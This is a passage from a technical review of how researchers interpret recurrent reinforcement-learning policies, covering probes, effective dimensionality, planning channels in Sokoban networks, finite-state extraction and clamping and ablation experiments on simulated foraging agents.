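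How well a variable can be decoded from an untrained network depends on the variable. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained GRUs on a task in which the agent and chance together choose a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent earns a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. It helps the agent to track whether the count so far is odd or even. GRUs could learn to do this perfectly from labelled examples. With a weak reward-based algorithm, however, a probe beat always guessing the more common answer by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and with PPO by 13 to 20, against a ceiling of about 46. A single 1 reverses the answer no matter how long ago it came, so a fading trace of recent inputs does little to help a probe decode it. The distance to a neighbour changes slowly and shows up in recent inputs, so a probe could well decode it from an untrained network. High scores for such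 variables in the fish are thus weaker evidence of learning than high scores for a variable like the odd-or-even count would be.

Running this control on the fish takes some care, because an untrained fish would swim aimlessly and meet different situations. In Hennig and colleagues' task, the network's output did not affect its later inputs, so trained and untrained networks received the same ones. For the fish, researchers could record the observations of trained fish and feed them to an untrained GRU. This would work less well for variables that concern the agent's own behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, uses new data for each stage of training because the targets depend on what the agent does.

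Behaviour can also create correlations between variables. If fish gather at food patches, a probe will have some success predicting the distance to neighbours from a hidden state that contains only information about food. Allchin addresses a related problem, that a trained agent may keep to a few situations that are easy to tell apart, by probing the agents on random play as well as on their own. For the fish, researchers could test the probe in environments where neighbours and food are placed independently.

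### How many directions the activity fills

A probe looks for one variable at a time. Effective dimensionality needs no target at all: it measures how many independent directions the hidden state's variation is spread over. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden state varies most during an episode, then the direction at right angles to it that has most of the remaining variation, and so on. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance, the effective dimensionality is

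D = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If three directions hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the variance, D is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. With equal shares, D would be exactly 3, and if one direction had nearly all the variance, D would be close to 1.

For four fish foraging among patches, Singh and colleagues found a D of 81.3 and needed 304 directions to account for 90% of the variance. They call the activity low-dimensional because 81.3 is far below the maximum of 512. That description fits the second result badly, because 304 is 59% of the maximum. If all 512 directions had equal variance, 461 would account for 90% of it.

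The two figures differ so much because squaring the shares of variance gives most of the weight to the largest ones. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the D largest directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance. If that holds for the fish, about 81 directions carry most of the variation, and another 220 or so account for the next 10 to 20 percentage points.

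Activity in Hennig and colleagues' networks was low-dimensional. In the two examples they plotted, two directions explained 83% and 79% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot could show most of the variation. Nobody can inspect 81 directions that way, let alone 304, so the fish's network is still hard to understand even though its activity is concentrated. The low-variance directions cannot safely be ignored either, because the fish's actions may depend strongly on them.

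The figure of 81.3 may also be too low. Chun and colleagues show that, with P independent samples of Q units, the measured value follows roughly

1/D(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D(true)

The Q term corrects for unrecorded units. Singh and colleagues recorded all 512, so the term is unnecessary if the question is about this particular network. The P term is still needed because successive steps are so alike that an episode contains far fewer independent samples than steps. With 200 independent samples and a true dimensionality of 100, the uncorrected estimate would be about 67.

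### Why dimensionality rises with group size

Singh and colleagues ran the same policy in groups of one to four fish. Effective dimensionality rose with each added fish, but stayed close to that of a solitary fish when they disabled the Knollenorgans. They conclude that long-range electric communication expands the network's range of states in social settings.

The layout of the input suggests a simpler explanation. Each of the three possible neighbours has its own 13 slots in the observation (12 Knollenorgan readings and a size), which hold zeros when that neighbour is absent. A solitary fish therefore has 39 inputs that stay at zero, and each added fish activates 13 of them. Disabling the Knollenorgans removes the readings and probably the sizes too.

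Extra inputs can raise the dimensionality (D) of a network's activity even if the network doesn't use them for social behaviour. Suppose a solitary fish's activity is spread equally across 10 directions, and each neighbour's inputs add 3 more of the same strength. D then rises from 10 to 13, 16 and 19 as neighbours are added, and stays at 10 if their inputs are turned off, a pattern that a random network could also show.

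One detail of the ablation favours the simpler explanation. Fish without Knollenorgans still sense each other at short range, and they bite each other more than intact fish do. If social interaction itself expanded the range of states, dimensionality should have risen at least slightly with group size in these fish, but it stayed flat. This result does not rule out a richer social computation in intact fish, because the ablation would remove the information that such a computation needs.

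Singh and colleagues checked whether the group-size effect depends on how many hidden units they include. They recalculated D from random subsets, down to 5% of the units, and still found differences between group sizes. But an effect of the input channels would also spread across many units, so this check cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A better test would be to give a solitary fish Knollenorgan readings recorded in a group. If the active input channels cause the rise in hidden-state dimensionality, it should rise about as much as in a real group, even though the fish has no others to interact with. Feeding the observations recorded at each group size to an untrained GRU would show how much of the rise occurs without training. If dimensionality rises more in the trained network, probes could test what information the extra directions carry.

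Singh and colleagues also report that the hidden units fluctuated less when another fish was nearby, and more in the smaller fish of a pair. Size is an input and also limits how fast a fish can swim, so the difference between large and small fish may have nothing to do with rank. The effect of a nearby fish is harder to interpret, because the analysis averages the fluctuations over each fish's whole episode before relating them to moments with and without company. It can show that hidden states fluctuated less overall in fish that spent more time near others, but not that a fish's hidden state fluctuates less when another fish approaches.

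## How do recurrent policies store memories and plans?

The probes on the electric fish do not show how the network keeps information from one step to the next, or how that information affects where the fish swims. Researchers have made more progress on these questions in single-agent experiments, the only kind this section covers. The environments contain food, predators, walls or boxes, but no second agent that learns.

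### Remembering food patches in ForageWorld

ForageWorld, the grid world of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, is the task closest to the fish's. The agent sees a window of 9 by 11 squares, about 1% of the arena. The food is cows, which appear at fixed places and slowly wander off. Eating depletes a patch for a while, so the agent has to leave, find food elsewhere and come back later. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight. An episode usually ends when the agent dies, and the next one takes place in a newly generated arena, so the weights cannot store the location of any particular patch. If the agent remembers a patch's location, it does so in its hidden state, which has 512 numbers, like the fish's.

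The reward for each step depends only on the agent's condition:

reward = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy))

Here, s is 1 when a level is above 5, −1 when it is below 5, and 0 when it is exactly 5. An agent in good condition earns 0.5 per step and loses 0.2 for each level that falls below the threshold. It earns nothing directly for exploring or returning to a patch.

Trained agents began an episode by looping out from the starting point and back, in one direction after another. Later they travelled more directly between patches they had already found. The short-lived agents without recurrence often got trapped in small local loops. This comparison shows that memory matters, without revealing what the agents store in it.

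Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 cases from five agents to find out what makes an agent return to one patch rather than another. The regression uses an agent's history at a patch to predict whether the agent chose that patch. A positive coefficient means that the agent was more likely to choose the patch when the corresponding variable was higher.

| History of the patch | Coefficient |
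|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | +0.53 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its own position there | +0.09 |
| Predator encounters | −0.09 |
| Past eating | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Past drinking | +0.01 (not significant) |

The standard errors are nearly equal, which suggests that the variables share a common scale. If so, one standard deviation more cows multiplies the odds of a return by about 1.7, while one standard deviation more predator encounters multiplies them by only 0.91. (The paper also describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, which contradicts the negative coefficient in its own regression output.)

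In a 2026 summary, the researchers conclude that the agent tracks these variables over hundreds or thousands of steps and uses them to choose. The regression supports this less strongly than its significance levels suggest. The reported log-likelihood of −5,019 implies that the model typically gives the actual outcome a probability of 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The regression also leaves out the distance to each patch. An agent that wandered with no memory of patches would still tend to come across nearby ones, which are often those it visited most recently. And since a choice counts only if the agent then eats, patches with many cows will appear among the choices more often even if the agent doesn't prefer them.

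### Where the position code came from

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fitted linear probes from the network's hidden state to the agent's position a given number of steps earlier or later, with a separate probe for each interval. They trained the probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The probes beat a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement for intervals of up to 50 to 100 steps, both into the past and into the future. This worked for coordinates measured from the starting point, but not from the agent's own body.

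The researchers interpret the decoding of future positions as a sign of implicit planning, but an agent's present position and heading reveal a good deal about where it will be 50 steps later, even if it has no plan. The agent moves at most one square per step, often keeps going in the same direction, and has to turn back at the edge of the arena. The decoding would suggest a plan only if it improved on a stricter baseline that predicts the future position from the true present position and the last few moves.

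The hidden state contained the agent's current position because the researchers had trained the network to estimate position from that state. An extra output estimated the agent's coordinates relative to its starting point, and training penalised the squared error of this estimate alongside the usual PPO objective.

Agents trained without this extra objective moved in almost the same way, but the accuracy of decoding their past and future positions dropped to chance. They performed just as well in small arenas but worse in large ones.

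The position code that the probes found came from the extra objective, not from reward alone. Agents without this code still made similar exploratory loops, so looping does not require a position code that a linear probe can read. These agents may encode position in a form that a linear probe misses, or use cruder information, such as how long ago they turned.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the poorer performance in large arenas to the missing position code. This is plausible because small errors in direction matter more over long distances. But an extra objective can also help a network learn in other ways, such as by providing a useful training signal when the reward is uninformative. A direct test would be to shift the encoded position in a trained agent's hidden state and see whether the agent heads for the wrong place. Without such a test, the position code supports only a level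 2 claim.

### Finding and changing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike a forager, the player sees the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to know where things are. It can still use its hidden state to work on a plan over several steps.

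The network in this research is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its hidden state is a stack of maps, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to look for a plan in these maps. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers stored at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw observation. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate during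 the 15 extra updates.

The researchers then tested whether the network uses these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's "never" vector to the hidden state at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of about the same size. The player pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of trials with the probe's vectors and 4% to 32% with random ones.

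This is level 3 evidence, because changing the decoded plan changes the behaviour in the predicted direction. The random vectors are a useful control, although their success rates varied widely between draws. These experiments do not establish how the network constructs the plan.

### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of that question for a DRC network trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which together hold the planned movements of the boxes and the player. Of the other 37, some mark targets or pass on the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

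Some path channels mostly represent the next ten steps, while others represent later steps. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. In that case, a long-term channel stores the later push until the player has made the earlier one. The short-term channel for the earlier direction then turns off and stops suppressing the short-term channel for the later direction, which becomes active.

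The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels. The network is convolutional, so the new value at each square depends on a 3 by 3 block of old values around it, and the same small grids of weights, called kernels, apply everywhere on the board. Some kernels detect boxes and targets in the image and start a path next to them. Others extend a path by one square, straight on or round a corner. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

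A made-up example shows how this works. A 3 by 3 grid has rows A to C from top to bottom and columns 1 to 3 from left to right. The box is on A1, the target is on C3, and there is a wall in the middle, on B2. If we ignore where the player has to stand, the box can reach the target by going down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The two channels are "down" and "right", and for simplicity the paths grow only backwards from the target. At the start, "right" is 1 on C2 and "down" is 1 on B3, because either push would put the box on the target. Each update extends both paths back by one push. The added push gets 0.8 times the value of the push after it if both go in the same direction, and 0.4 times if the direction changes.

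| Update | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | right on C2: 1 | down on B3: 1 |
| 1 | right on C1: 0.8 | down on A3: 0.8 |
| 2 | down on B1: 0.32 | right on A2: 0.32 |
| 3 | down on A1: 0.256 | right on A1: 0.256 |

Both paths have now reached the box with equal strength. To settle the tie, each channel reinforces itself and suppresses the other. Suppose that "down" reinforces itself slightly more:

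new down = 1.5 · down − 0.8 · right

new right = 1.4 · right − 0.8 · down

After three rounds on A1, "down" is at 0.16 and "right" is just below zero, so the player pushes the box down.

The same rules can make the policy abandon a path that runs into a wall. If there is another wall on C1, and walls put a value of −1 in the path channels, the extension rule gives B1 a value of 0.4 × −1 = −0.4 and then gives A1 −0.32. "Right" still has 0.256 on A1, so it wins.

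Taufeeque and colleagues found all these elements in the real network. Kernels for going straight on have larger weights than kernels for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot continue. They also tested a level with two equally good routes, like those in the example. The network settled on the down-first route within a few updates, partly because that route's channel reinforces itself more strongly. When they set the weights between the two competing channels to zero, both plans stayed active.

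### Tests of the Sokoban account

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had kept from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. Erasing this information from all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels alone does not explain the difference.

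In another test, the researchers tried to change the player's next action by editing channel values. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing the player channels in 53.2%. Vectors from earlier linear probes worked in 82.5% of cases for box movements and 20.7% for player movements. The researchers attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, though the gap is small for boxes. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that pass the chosen action directly to the output, so it confirms what those channels do but is little evidence about planning.

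The researchers also tested the backtracking mechanism by finding moments when a planned path was fading next to a square with a negative value, and making that value positive. This stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

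According to this account, the player usually takes the shorter of two routes because short paths usually connect first, not because the network compares their lengths. This leads to predictions that someone watching the player would be unlikely to make. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a starting hidden state that contained a 13-step route and a 7-step route, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the 13-step route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

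In the toy example, a path weakened as it grew. This predicts that paths in the real network will also weaken on large boards, and they do when they extend well beyond the distances seen in training. The original network solved a zigzag level up to a size of 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 allowed it to solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This is level 4 evidence, since the researchers knew which weights to change and why.

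The account does not yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Turning a policy into a finite-state machine

Most recurrent policies have no map to inspect. One alternative is to replace the continuous hidden state with a short list of distinct memory states. The result is a Moore machine, which consists of a list of states with one action each and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to extract one from a trained policy:

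1. Run the policy and record its hidden states and processed observations.
2. Train one small network to compress the hidden states and another to compress the observations. Each has to reconstruct the original from a code whose elements can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through these codes. If its score drops, retrain it to match the original policy's action probabilities.
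4. Run the new policy, treat each distinct memory code as a state, and record which observation leads from which state to which.
5. Merge states to get the smallest machine that behaves in the same way.

Koul and colleagues extracted state machines from policies with 32 GRU units that play Atari games. The Pong machine had about 380 states at first, which they reduced to three or four without lowering its score. In the three-state machine, each observation led to the same action regardless of the current state, so they concluded that the policy didn't use memory. The Bowling machine had only one kind of observation, so the policy was playing a fixed sequence of moves whatever was on the screen.

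The conversion can also lose behaviour. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. The codes did not capture a rare situation in which the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, objected to the last step because the smallest machine can merge states that have different meanings. For example, a forager might have one memory state for coming from the north patch and another for coming from the south patch, and swim straight ahead in both. In the recordings, it meets a rock only on the way from the north patch, and turns left, and it meets weeds only on the way from the south patch, and turns right. The two states can then merge, because a single state that turns left at rocks and right at weeds reproduces every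 recorded run. The merged machine no longer shows that the forager remembered where it came from. It would also turn left at a rock on the way from the south patch, which the original forager might not do.

The Pong machines are especially vulnerable to this. Before merging, one had 380 states and 374 kinds of observation, so most observations probably occurred in only one state. The recordings would then rarely show two states responding differently to the same observation, so little would prevent states from being merged.

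Danesh and colleagues kept the full state machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow, which left the points where the observation decides what happens next. Then they removed branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In one Pong policy, a single decision point remained after simplification. The choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds, and removing it lost no points. They could reduce all seven Atari policies they studied to fixed sequences of moves in this way.

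According to one analysis, a Pong policy reacts to the screen without memory. According to the other, it can follow a memorised sequence without the screen. Both descriptions can reproduce the score because this version of the game has no randomness. The same moves always produce the same images, so an image and a step count contain the same information. An experimenter would have to disturb the game to distinguish between the two descriptions.

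The method works best when a task is simple. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Danesh and colleagues obtained a machine with two decision points. It pushes left until the top of the pole starts moving right, then pushes right. For Lunar Lander, a harder task with random variation, a machine with 1,426 states had 195 decision points, and pruning removed only 11 of them. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced largely separate sets of states. A foraging group would probably cause the same difficulty, because its members rarely repeat exactly the same movements.

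### Memories that take the form of loops

A memory can be a path that the hidden state follows repeatedly, as well as a fixed value or a separate state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents to find a goal in 10 by 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 by 3 squares around them. After reaching the goal, an agent restarted the same maze with its hidden state intact. After some exploration, it settled on a route and repeated it. Its hidden state then settled into a closed loop, completing one cycle per run through the maze.

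The loop was stable: when the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the agent's position, the agent soon returned to it. They measured this by running two almost identical copies of the agent and its environment and tracking the distance δ between them:

λ = average of log( δ(t+1) / δ(t) )

If λ is −0.01, the distance shrinks by about 1% per step, and 37% of it remains after 100 steps. λ was negative in trained policies and positive in untrained ones, where small differences grew. Li and colleagues found loops in GRUs, simpler recurrent networks and a newer design called Mamba. The loops appeared in policies trained on mazes and several video games, with both PPO and an evolutionary search.

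Similar routes also had loops close together in the hidden state. To test whether this arrangement matters for behaviour, the researchers set the hidden state to a point on the loop for the best route, keeping only the few directions that corresponded most closely to the routes and randomising the rest. The agents then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. This advantage disappeared when the researchers randomised those directions and kept the others, so those directions carry the memory of the route.

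It is unclear how far this applies to foragers. Li and colleagues suggest that repeatedly returning the agent to the same start drives the hidden state into a loop by making the network's input nearly periodic. They did not study tasks without such repetition. A fish in a tank with moving competitors and disappearing food has no fixed route to repeat. Its hidden state could still recover from small disturbances, and researchers could test this with the measure λ, which does not require a loop.

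### Spatial and flat hidden states

The Sokoban network is much easier to trace than the GRU of a typical forager, mainly because its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so a value's place shows which square it concerns. Researchers can look at a channel, see a line of high values leading from a box to a target, and guess what it means. A GRU's hidden state is a list, and a unit's place in it doesn't indicate what the unit might represent. ForageWorld also takes place on a grid, but its agents have a GRU, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues needed a regression on all 512 units to find the agent's position.

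The weights are easier to read too. On a Sokoban board of 10 by 10 squares, each channel contains 100 numbers. Connecting every number in one channel to every number in another would take 10,000 weights, but a kernel links the two channels with nine. The position of a large weight among the nine shows which way activity spreads. A GRU with 512 units has about 786,000 weights between its own units, and their positions don't show a direction in this way.

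Even after researchers find the relevant directions in a GRU, the interactions between them are hard to trace because the gates change their strength over time. Smaller networks are easier to analyze. The swarming controller of Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, has 40 hidden units with at most 1,600 connections between them.

Researchers could also train foragers with a spatial hidden state, but this would be harder to design than for Sokoban, where the network receives the whole board from a fixed viewpoint. A forager senses the world from its own moving body. A map centred on its body would have to shift and rotate as it moved, while a map fixed to the arena would require the forager to know its own position. A forager with a spatial hidden state might also solve the task differently from one with a GRU. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that even in Sokoban, a network with a different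 architecture may learn a different algorithm.

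## Does changing the hidden state change behaviour?

Most foraging agents lack the kind of editable map found in the hidden state of Sokoban agents, so researchers have to find units or directions that seem to matter, overwrite them while the agent is running, and check whether its behaviour changes. The result depends on the values that replace the originals, as it does when a sensor is disabled.

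### Ways to change a hidden state

In the table, h is the whole hidden state and hᵢ is one of its units. The arrow means the experimenter replaces the value on the left with the one on the right after every update.

| Intervention | Change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | hᵢ ← 0 | Does behaviour change if the unit contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | hᵢ ← average of hᵢ in normal runs | Does behaviour depend on how the unit varies? |
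| Clamping | hᵢ ← c | What does the agent do if the unit stays at a chosen value c? |
| Steering vector | h ← h + α · v | Does a push of size α in direction v shift behaviour as predicted? |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both clamp a unit to a constant c, which is either zero or the unit's average, but they can give different results. Suppose a unit is always 1 and adds half its value to the agent's turning speed. The unit carries no information because it never changes, yet setting it to zero lowers the turning speed by 0.5 and the agent veers off course. Setting it to its average changes nothing. Mean ablation is therefore the better test of whether the network uses information in the unit.

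Clamping a unit to some other value can test a more specific idea. For example, if a unit's activation is high in hungry agents, holding it high in a well-fed agent should make that agent behave as if it were hungry. But the clamp also stops the unit from responding to anything else.

A steering vector preserves those responses and adds a constant to the hidden state. It can change every unit at once, so it suits a variable that a probe finds spread across a large network. Its size is hard to choose because a small vector may have no effect and a large one may move the hidden state far outside its normal range.

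### Hunger and swarming

Chaturvedi and colleagues used clamping to study why their foragers gather in groups. The foragers share one evolved 40-unit CTRNN. Each of a forager's sensing rays measures the distance to the first patch or forager it hits and how much food that object holds. A forager also senses its own speed, its stored food, the latest change in that store, and how many objects it overlaps.

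A patch shrinks by 20% per step while a forager feeds on it and otherwise grows by 10% per step, up to a limit. Many trained foragers swam in small circles that took them in and out of a patch, which gave the food time to recover. Others travelled further and fed briefly at many patches. Foragers on the same patch split the food equally, so a neighbour can be a competitor, but it can also be a sign of food.

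To test whether the foragers gather only because they are attracted to the same patches, the researchers removed all the food and ran ten foragers for 2,000 steps. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell to about 17 units, less than two body widths. When the researchers disabled the foragers' ability to sense each other, the foragers circled near their starting points and the distance stayed at about 36 units. Ten points scattered at random in a square 200 units wide, the size used in the test with food, would average about 37. The foragers therefore showed no sign of attraction or avoidance when they could not sense each other.

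This ablation is easier to interpret than the electric fish ablations. The researchers fixed every ray at its normal reading for empty space. With no food in the arena, the foragers had no other sense that could conflict with this reading.

They then restored sensing and held every forager's stored food at a fixed level for 20,000 steps. With less stored food, the foragers gathered faster and ended up closer together. This result alone does not show that a forager's own hunger draws it towards others, because the rays also detect how much food a neighbour has stored, so each forager in a hungry group sees hungry neighbours.

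Chaturvedi and colleagues relate the result to the asset-protection principle from behavioural ecology, under which well-fed animals avoid risks that starving ones accept. The foragers' training gives no obvious reason for such a difference. A forager's score is the average amount of food it holds at the end, so an extra unit is worth the same to a hungry forager as to a well-fed one. A simpler explanation is that foragers with little stored food have often failed to find a patch, and following a neighbour may lead them to one. Well-fed foragers are more likely to be near food already.

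### Clamping two hidden units

The researchers next looked for the effect of stored food inside the network:

1. They placed one forager in an empty arena, fixed its stored food at 10, 20, 30 or 40, and recorded its hidden units. The forager swam in small circles.
2. They looked for units whose activity shifted steadily with the food level. Most units stayed near +1 or −1 regardless. Only units 30 and 34 tracked stored food, moving towards +1 as it decreased.
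3. They added a stationary forager with a stored food level of 15, placed 50 units straight ahead of the first.
4. They fixed the first forager's stored food at 20, 25, 30 or 35. In one condition all its hidden units were free to change. In the other, the researchers clamped units 30 and 34 at +1, their value when stored food is 10.
5. They measured how many steps it took for the distance between the two to fall below 10 units, or one body width, using five runs per condition.

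| Stored food | Steps to arrival, units free | Steps to arrival, units clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | No arrival within 10,000 | 709 |

When the two units were not clamped, the forager took longer to arrive when it had more stored food. The neighbour's stored food was the same throughout, so this difference comes from the forager's own. Clamping the units made the forager arrive at least six times sooner at every level of stored food. This is level 3 evidence that the units influence when a forager reaches its neighbour.

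In the Donders Institute blog post *Linking neuroscience to social-science using AI-agents*, Chaturvedi describes the clamp as tricking the agents into sensing that they were hungry. The trick was only partial, since the network still received the true food level as input, and the clamped forager still took longer when it had more food, from 86 steps at a food level of 20 to 709 at 35. If units 30 and 34 were the only route from stored food to behaviour, clamping them would have made the four measured times roughly equal. So some of the effect of stored food must pass through other units, unless the differences are due to chance in the small number of runs.

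### Missing controls

The clamp may have produced the fastest arrival, 86 steps, simply by stopping the forager from circling. The neighbour was 40 units directly ahead, and a forager's top speed is about half a unit per step, so the shortest possible trip takes about 80 steps. The clamped forager must therefore have swum almost straight ahead at nearly full speed. The slower arrivals do not rule out this explanation, since the forager may have circled for a while first or swum more slowly.

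The researchers could easily test whether the clamped forager is approaching its neighbour or just swimming straight. They could place the neighbour to one side, so that the forager has to turn towards it, or remove the neighbour and see whether the forager still leaves its circle. They could also inspect the weights from units 30 and 34 to the network's speed and turning commands. Each command is a weighted sum of the 40 units, so only four weights connect these two units directly to movement. If those weights are large, the clamp may act mainly by changing how the forager swims.

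The study also lacks a test in the opposite direction. If the units signal stored food, clamping them to their high-food value should delay a hungry forager's approach. The researchers could also clamp the units to their usual value at the forager's actual food level. This would remove only the units' fluctuations, whereas holding them at +1 also changes their average. If this second clamp also sped up the approach, the change in average would not be the explanation.

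Clamping other pairs of units would show whether the effect is specific to units 30 and 34. Many of the other units are already near +1, so clamping those to +1 would do almost nothing. A fair control would have to move the other units by as much as the original clamp moved units 30 and 34.

The biggest gap is that the clamping test used one moving forager and one stationary one, not a swarm. A clamped forager might approach a stationary neighbour but fail to stay with one that swims away. To link the units to grouping, the researchers would have to clamp them in several moving foragers and measure whether a well-fed group gathers as closely as a hungry one.

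Chaturvedi and colleagues claim to have found a contributing cause of the start of grouping, not a complete mechanism. They note that the effect's size varies between training runs and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work.

### A command neuron in an earlier forager

Some of these controls appear in much older work. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved recurrent networks of 15 to 50 neurons. Each agent searched a walled grid for food, which lay only in one corner, and had to avoid poison scattered across the whole grid. It could sense its own square and the three ahead, but not other agents.

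Successful agents switched between exploring, when they moved in straight lines and ignored items to either side, and grazing, when they stayed in a small area and turned to check nearby items. One neuron controlled the switch. Clamping it on made the agent explore and clamping it off made the agent graze, wherever the agent was. These opposite effects are strong evidence for the neuron's role, and the swarming study has no comparable result.

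In agents with no sense of their position, this "command neuron" also served as a memory. It switched off whenever the agent ate, then back on after a varying number of steps. The agent therefore kept grazing while it was finding food and went exploring soon after it stopped finding any.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this description by replacing the neuron's activity with a random rule. The neuron switched off after a meal. At each later step, it switched back on with probability 0.8 if the agent sensed a wall and 0.1 if it did not. With this rule, the agent scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 means eating all the food and no poison, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This test was much more demanding than clamping, and a description with only two numbers preserved most of the agent's performance.

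The researchers also clamped every interneuron (a neuron that is neither an input nor an output) in one agent to its average, one at a time. Only clamping the command neuron significantly reduced the agent's score. They say the other interneurons still matter because their combined activity determines when the command neuron switches back on, which clamping them one at a time did not reveal.

The agent in that test had an unusually simple network. Other agents, which had to find food in the middle of the arena, also switched between kinds of behaviour, but no single neuron was responsible.

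### When units can replace each other

Hidden units can overlap in function, as the fish's two short-range senses do. Ablating one unit at a time can then miss important units. Suppose a forager has two hidden units, A and B, that both switch on when it finds food, and it circles near the food if either is on. It eats 10 pellets per episode when it circles and 4 when it doesn't. A second forager has the same units but circles only if both are on. The table shows how much each forager eats with different units working.

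| Working units | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 4 |
| B only | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

The first forager loses no pellets when either A or B is ablated alone, but it loses 6 when both are ablated. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would therefore conclude, wrongly, that neither matters. The second forager loses 6 pellets when either unit is ablated alone, so adding the two losses gives 12, twice what the memory contributes.

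Clamping a unit on can reveal effects that ablation misses. Switching on either A or B makes the first forager circle in an empty part of the arena. Units 30 and 34 in the swarming controller could be similarly redundant, since both track stored food, but the researchers clamped them together, so we don't know whether one would have been enough. Clamping each separately would answer this, and ablating them separately and together would show whether either can replace the other.

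### Sharing out the credit

With more units, testing a few pairs is not enough, because three or more units may be able to stand in for each other. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) addressed this with the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the payoff of a joint effort fairly among the participants. Eytan Ruppin was an author of both this paper and the command-neuron study.

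To calculate it, start with all units ablated and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each time, record how much the score rises or falls. A unit's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. With two units, there are two orders, so if v is the score with the listed units working, the value for A is:

φ(A) = ½ · [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)]

For the forager that needs only one unit, this is ½ · (10 − 4) + ½ · (10 − 10) = 3. B also gets 3, and the two values sum to the 6 pellets that the memory adds to the score. A unit that never affects the score gets zero.

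The forager that needs both units gives the same values, because ½ · (4 − 4) + ½ · (10 − 4) is also 3. The Shapley value shows that A and B matter equally, but not whether they replace each other or depend on each other. A measure of their interaction can distinguish the two cases:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This is −6 when either unit is enough and +6 when both are needed.

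In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) show how much the choice of method can matter. They studied a small evolved network that played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing one neuron on its own had almost no effect on the score, yet that neuron had the highest Shapley value in the network, so its contribution must have appeared mostly when other neurons were also silent.

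Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Silencing the whole neuron, which also removes this connection, did almost no harm. The damage therefore came from the neuron continuing to run without its self-connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the network's most important contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

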